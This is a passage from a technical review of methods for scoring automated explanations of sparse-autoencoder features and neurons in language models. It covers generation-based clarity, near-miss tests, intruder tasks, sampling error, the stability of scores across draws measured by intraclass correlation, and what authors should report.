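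These figures are historical, since they concern neurons in a 2019 model and labels GPT-4 wrote in 2023. The test counts any activation above zero, which is somewhat harsh on explanations meant for a neuron's strongest activations. The measured precision also depends on how GPT-3.5 interprets vague wording. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks, and over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to".

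### Text generated from the explanation

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes a measure called clarity, which compares a feature's activations on passages that a model wrote from the feature's label with its activations on random natural text. If $P$ is the probability that a generated passage activates the feature more than a natural one does, clarity is $|2P - 1|$, so 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation.

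Two other measures, responsiveness and purity, use only natural text, drawn from the highest activations and from lower parts of the range. A model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept. Responsiveness measures how well activation separates the passages that express it from those that don't. Purity is the average precision, which drops when passages without the concept also activate the feature strongly.

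One of their examples has the same fault as the broad "stop" label. The feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its label is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate the feature contain "belt". Clarity is low because a model that reads only the label writes about belts, which does not activate the feature.

The table gives average scores for about 1,000 features each from a smaller and a larger SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

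| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity fell most in the larger SAE, as one would expect if more specific features need more specific labels. Puri and colleagues also sampled a published set of labels for Llama 3.1 8B neurons and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the rest of the sample. Those labels were only slightly better in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity. Choosing labels by simulation score therefore did not remove neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

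Clarity uses random comparison text, so it tests whether the label is specific enough to produce activating passages but not whether the feature also fires on close alternatives. Like generation scoring, it can fail to detect that a label is too narrow. The natural-text measures drop every passage that the rater calls a partial match, and these probably include many near misses. Partial matches are also the hardest passages to rate. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of them, compared with 93% of the passages without the concept.

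Oikarinen and colleagues identify a more general problem. Evaluations that use generated text usually treat all other text as lacking the concept, although some of it has the concept. Metrics that tolerate these missing labels hide the problem, but they also favour explanations that are too specific. The researchers suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, then combining them, as the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL neurons did.

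### Text that activates similar features

Real text can supply near misses too, because features with similar directions in the SAE often respond to similar text. EleutherAI took each feature's ten nearest neighbours and used the ten strongest excerpts from each neighbour as non-activating items in detection. Balanced accuracy fell from over 0.8 to about chance, and rose again with more distant neighbours.

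EleutherAI had not removed excerpts on which the feature itself fired, and similar features often fire together. A scorer would lose points for correctly accepting such an excerpt. This makes the results weaker evidence that the labels described a general area but could not pick out one feature in it.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let $c$ be the share of neighbour excerpts on which the feature also fires, $R$ the rate at which the scorer accepts firing excerpts, and $F$ the rate at which it accepts neighbour excerpts that are truly silent. Then

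$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)(R-F)$$

A score of 0.8 on random text means that $R - F$ is 0.6. If the labels worked equally well on neighbour excerpts where the feature doesn't fire, the score would fall to 0.55 only if the feature fired on five out of every six neighbour excerpts. Near-duplicate features could overlap that much, but it seems more likely that the labels were also too vague.

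*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes the overlap, which is simple because the pipeline has already stored the feature's activations. It is harder to deal with a large SAE that has split one concept among several features whose differences have no short description. A low score would then reflect the SAE as much as the label.

### Near misses written to order

Researchers can also ask a language model to write sentences that almost fit an explanation. EleutherAI considered this difficult in 2024 because models were not good at writing text that nearly contains a concept. Puri and colleagues avoided it for a similar reason, comparing it to asking a model not to think about pink elephants.

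Parkhamchuk and Payne used such text and had their agent run every sentence through the model under study. Whether a sentence counted as a counterexample depended on its stored activation, so a badly written one did little harm. The agent could write sentences that should activate a feature, sentences that should not, matched pairs that differ in only one element, and sentences meant to break its current hypothesis. For one feature, it tried sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" was not enough to activate the feature, which responded to recorded evidence.

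This method comes closest to the missing test for the broad "stop" label. It costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, including writing the label, while detection with an open model costs about 0.6 cents. It also depends on the agent proposing the right alternatives.

### Careful labels that scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison with human experts can serve as another control if we assume that careful labels should score well. The experts scored far below Delphi in detection and fuzzing, while the agent came close to Delphi, with 0.81 in detection and 0.77 in fuzzing. But the embedding scores, which don't depend on a scorer applying the label's wording, were almost equal, at 0.86 for the experts and 0.88 for both automatic methods. This suggests that the scorer had trouble with the qualifications in the experts' labels.

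One expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 0.31 in detection and 0.27 in fuzzing, although manual tests supported it. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the scorer used the label but drew the wrong conclusions from it. Another expert label described a feature's effect, anticipating words about applications, and scored 0.55 in detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 0.86. Tests made of excerpts cannot reward a correct account of what a feature does to the output. Harder non-activating text would at least reward careful boundaries in a label, which add almost nothing to its score against random text.

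The study also grouped its 27 features by token concentration, meaning the share of total activation on the most common token.

| Token concentration | Features | Best score by any method | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The groups are small, but as in Heap and colleagues' findings, features tied to a single token were the easiest to score well on. Despite Delphi's high average, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of its labels faulty in a separate check of 50 features. Seven missed part of the activity or claimed too much, seven overlooked that the feature was mainly about the output, three were unclear and two were wrong.

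### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can come from a confusing feature, a bad label or a weak scorer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the label from the test. A judge sees five excerpts with highlighted tokens and has to pick the "intruder", which activates other features but not the one being tested. The other four activate the tested feature and come from the same tenth of its activation range. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

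The two researchers did the task on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings in the earlier study. However, the people and the model did the same task here. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27%, so the test needs a capable judge.

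If a feature does well in the intruder test but its label does badly in detection, the problem is probably the label or how the scorer reads it. The test can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. A "papers" feature from a random model would pass easily, because "papers" would be highlighted in four excerpts but not in the intruder. The intruder's highlights are on random tokens, so they need the same checks as the marks in fuzzing.

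Paulo and Belrose also used the task to compare strong and weak activations of the same feature. All five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest excerpts 51% of the time, so weak activations often look different from strong ones. When the intruder was strong and the other four were weak, it was right only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

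## Repeated scoring with newly drawn excerpts

Each test uses only a sample of the available excerpts, so scoring the same explanation again on new excerpts will usually give a different number. If scores change a lot from one draw to the next, a single score is weak evidence about an individual feature.

### Sampling error in a small test

Suppose an explanation has a true recall of 0.8 and never leads the scorer to accept a silent excerpt, so its true balanced accuracy is 0.9. In a test with five activating excerpts, the scorer might accept all five or only three, purely by chance. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true value, is

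$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n_+} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_-}}$$

where $R$ is the recall, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of activating and silent excerpts. For this explanation it comes to $0.2/\sqrt{n_+}$.

| Excerpts of each kind | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.02 | Almost 0 |

With five excerpts of each kind, the explanation also scores 0.8 or less about a quarter of the time. These errors largely cancel in an average over many features. Over 1,000 features, the standard error of the average is about 0.003. A small test can therefore give a precise average for an SAE even if its scores for individual features are unreliable.

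Comparing two explanations takes more excerpts. If their recalls are 0.8 and 0.7, their balanced accuracies differ by 0.05. With separate samples, that gap reaches twice its standard error at about 150 excerpts of each kind. Scoring both explanations on the same excerpts should reduce the number needed.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves limits on this error for several metrics, using neurons in image models as examples. For most of the metrics, the limit shrinks with the square root of the test's size. For AUROC, it also depends on the share $\rho$ of positive items, through a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. If the concept occurs in one item in 1,000, the limit is about 16 times as high as for an even mixture of the same size, and matching the even mixture's limit would take about 250 times as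 many items. This is a good statistical reason to oversample activating excerpts.

### Scoring the same features five times

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues measured how much scores change. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B. They scored explanations by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the measure Puri and colleagues introduced. In each experiment, they changed one thing and aimed for about 250 active features.

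| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (mixed text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code |
| Draw | Five draws of 10 excerpts from a feature's 100 top-activating ones, with a new explanation each time |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| SAE design | Three designs trained on the same model |

They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

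$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

To estimate it from $m$ draws, let $B$ be $m$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and let $W$ be the variance of one feature's scores across draws, averaged over features. The estimate is $(B - W)/(B + (m-1)W)$. The table shows scores for three hypothetical features on a first draw and two possible second draws.

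| Feature | First draw | Second draw, consistent | Second draw, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ICC with the first draw | | 0.86 | −0.22 |

The average is 0.7 every time, so it doesn't show that the inconsistent draw has changed the order of the features. A negative ICC estimate means that a feature's scores differ from each other more than expected from the features' averages. The study counts an ICC below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or above as good.

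These are the results, with Pythia's value before Apertus's in each cell.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

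Drawing new excerpts made scores on every metric inconsistent, while rewording the explanation barely changed simulation or detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made them look more alike. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote the same label in three of the five draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Checking that the explanations agree would not have revealed the problem with simulation.

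### The draw compared with the SAE design

The researchers also divided the variance in scores among the factors they had changed. The table leaves out the explainer and the wording, and again lists Pythia first.

| Metric | Corpus | Draw | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 0%, 0% |
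| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 0%, 1% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59% for the draw in Pythia's simulation scores, and the researchers call the estimates approximate. The shares also depend on how much the compared versions differed. Going from web pages to computer code is a large change, and the design's share would have been even smaller if the three SAEs had been closer in quality.

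A researcher who compares two SAE designs on a single draw of excerpts could easily mistake the effect of the draw for a difference between the designs. On Pythia, the largest gap in average simulation score between two designs was 0.15, while the average for the same features differed by 0.65 between two draws.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
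|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The simulation averages rise and fall together in the two models, although the models and their features are unrelated. Independent random draws for each feature would not produce this pattern. Each draw probably shifted all the scores at once, perhaps because a random seed picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 excerpts. If so, part of the instability comes from how this study drew its excerpts, and other pipelines may not have this problem.

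Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing the order of the features. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the order of the features was still close to random.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Average detection and fuzzing scores barely changed between draws, but the top-ranked features did. The researchers compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of draws and divided the overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For detection, this ratio was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. Chance gives about 0.4 shared features out of ten on Pythia, so even there two draws shared fewer than one top-ten feature on average. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with about two shared features. After a rewording, Pythia's detection lists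 shared about nine out of ten.

The size of the test explains much of this. Detection used ten activating and ten silent excerpts, so scores could only change in steps of 0.05. Sampling error alone could produce the standard deviation across features, which was also about 0.05. Many features must have had the same score, so the top ten depended partly on how the ranking broke ties.

Larger tests should give more consistent scores. With the 100 excerpts of each kind that Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error of any balanced accuracy is below 0.04. If detection scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 across features, about three times that in the smaller test, and sampling error were the only source of inconsistency, the ICC would be about 0.95. Redrawing the explainer's excerpts as well would lower the ICC, but nobody has reported that experiment.

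The prompt may have made the simulation scores less reliable. The version in the study's appendix asks for one number per excerpt instead of one per token. If the researchers used it as printed, each score was a correlation over perhaps ten or twenty numbers. Correlations over ten pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33, and the simulation scores in a draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35. The result is therefore weak evidence about simulation on hundreds of tokens.

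### Consistency is not accuracy

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests whether scores are repeatable, which it explicitly distinguishes from whether they are right. A score can be repeatable but wrong. For example, the broad "stop" label would get a perfect score in about nine out of ten draws of 100 random silent excerpts.

An inconsistent score is also not always an error. A feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on computer code may respond to something that code rarely contains. One Pythia feature got a label about bacteria and infection from the Pile and a label about computer viruses from code, and both could plausibly belong to one broader concept. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88 across the corpora. The researchers argue that specialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, both general text collections.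 That seems right, but changing the corpus also changes the excerpts, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The ICC falls when features have similar scores, even if the measurement error stays the same. On Apertus, detection had a higher ICC across four corpora (0.41) than across five draws from one corpus (0.07), probably because scores varied almost three times as much between features in the corpus experiment. Fuzzing's averages across draws were only 0.52 to 0.54, barely above guessing, so it had few real differences to measure. The study's version of fuzzing also differs from the usual one, so its low values may not carry over.

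The experiments used one scorer and one layer of each model, and the authors do not claim that the results hold for others. Many of the features also activated too rarely for the design. In the Pile sample of 10,000 excerpts, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had ten or more activating excerpts. For the rest, the intended pool of 100 top-activating excerpts must either be smaller or include excerpts that do not activate the feature.

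### Choosing between explanations of the same feature

Chen found a similar limit in October 2026 when comparing explanations of the same feature. Most features had two explanations. To measure the noise, Chen randomly split each test set, the stored excerpts and the natural windows, in half 2,000 times. The best explanation differed between the two halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other. It differed for 29% when the halves came from different sets, so how the sets were built made no detectable difference.

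Guessing would give a disagreement of about 52%, so the scores contain some information. If every feature had two explanations and each half gave the better one a higher score 82% of the time, two halves would disagree about 30% of the time. This accuracy is useful for choosing labels in bulk but too low for concluding that one particular label is better. The scorer's randomness does not explain the disagreement, since scoring identical excerpts again gave almost identical predictions (correlation above 0.99).

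The same test sets were much better at ranking different features. The noise limit on their rank correlation, about 0.9, also comes from split halves, with one number predicted per token and the explanations held fixed. This is strong evidence that redrawing excerpts need not change a ranking much, even with only ten excerpts per feature. Differences between features are often large, whereas two explanations of one feature tend to pass and fail on the same excerpts.

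Yan and colleagues show this uncertainty by reporting a short list of explanations instead of a single winner. They resample the test data with replacement 100 times, choose the best explanation each time, and keep the most frequent winners until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. When the candidates are fixed and the scorer's answers are stored, resampling needs no further model calls. However, it is misleading on very small sets. If the scorer accepts all five activating excerpts, every resample has a recall of 1 and the spread is zero, although the scorer would accept all five about a third of the time for an explanation with a true recall of 0.8.

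### What an author should report

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a checklist of what papers should report when they publish scores: the corpus, the number of activating excerpts and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. It suggests a minimum ICC of 0.5 and a minimum top-ranked overlap of twice the chance level.

The checklist omits the silent excerpts and the scorer, and both can change a score substantially. An author should give the number of silent excerpts and say whether they are random or come from similar features. Authors should also publish the standard deviation of a feature's score across draws, because readers can compare it directly with the difference a paper claims, unlike an ICC. For example, an author might write, "We used 100 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, ten from each decile, and 100 random silent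 excerpts, all from the Pile. We scored each feature on five draws with the explanation fixed, and the typical standard deviation was 0.03."

Repeated runs measure variation in the test alone if the explanation stays fixed, and in the whole pipeline if a new one is written for each draw, so an author should say which was done. Both are inexpensive on a sample of features. Five detection runs on 250 features, with 200 excerpts per feature in each run, would cost about 15 dollars at the prices Paulo and colleagues estimate for an open scorer.
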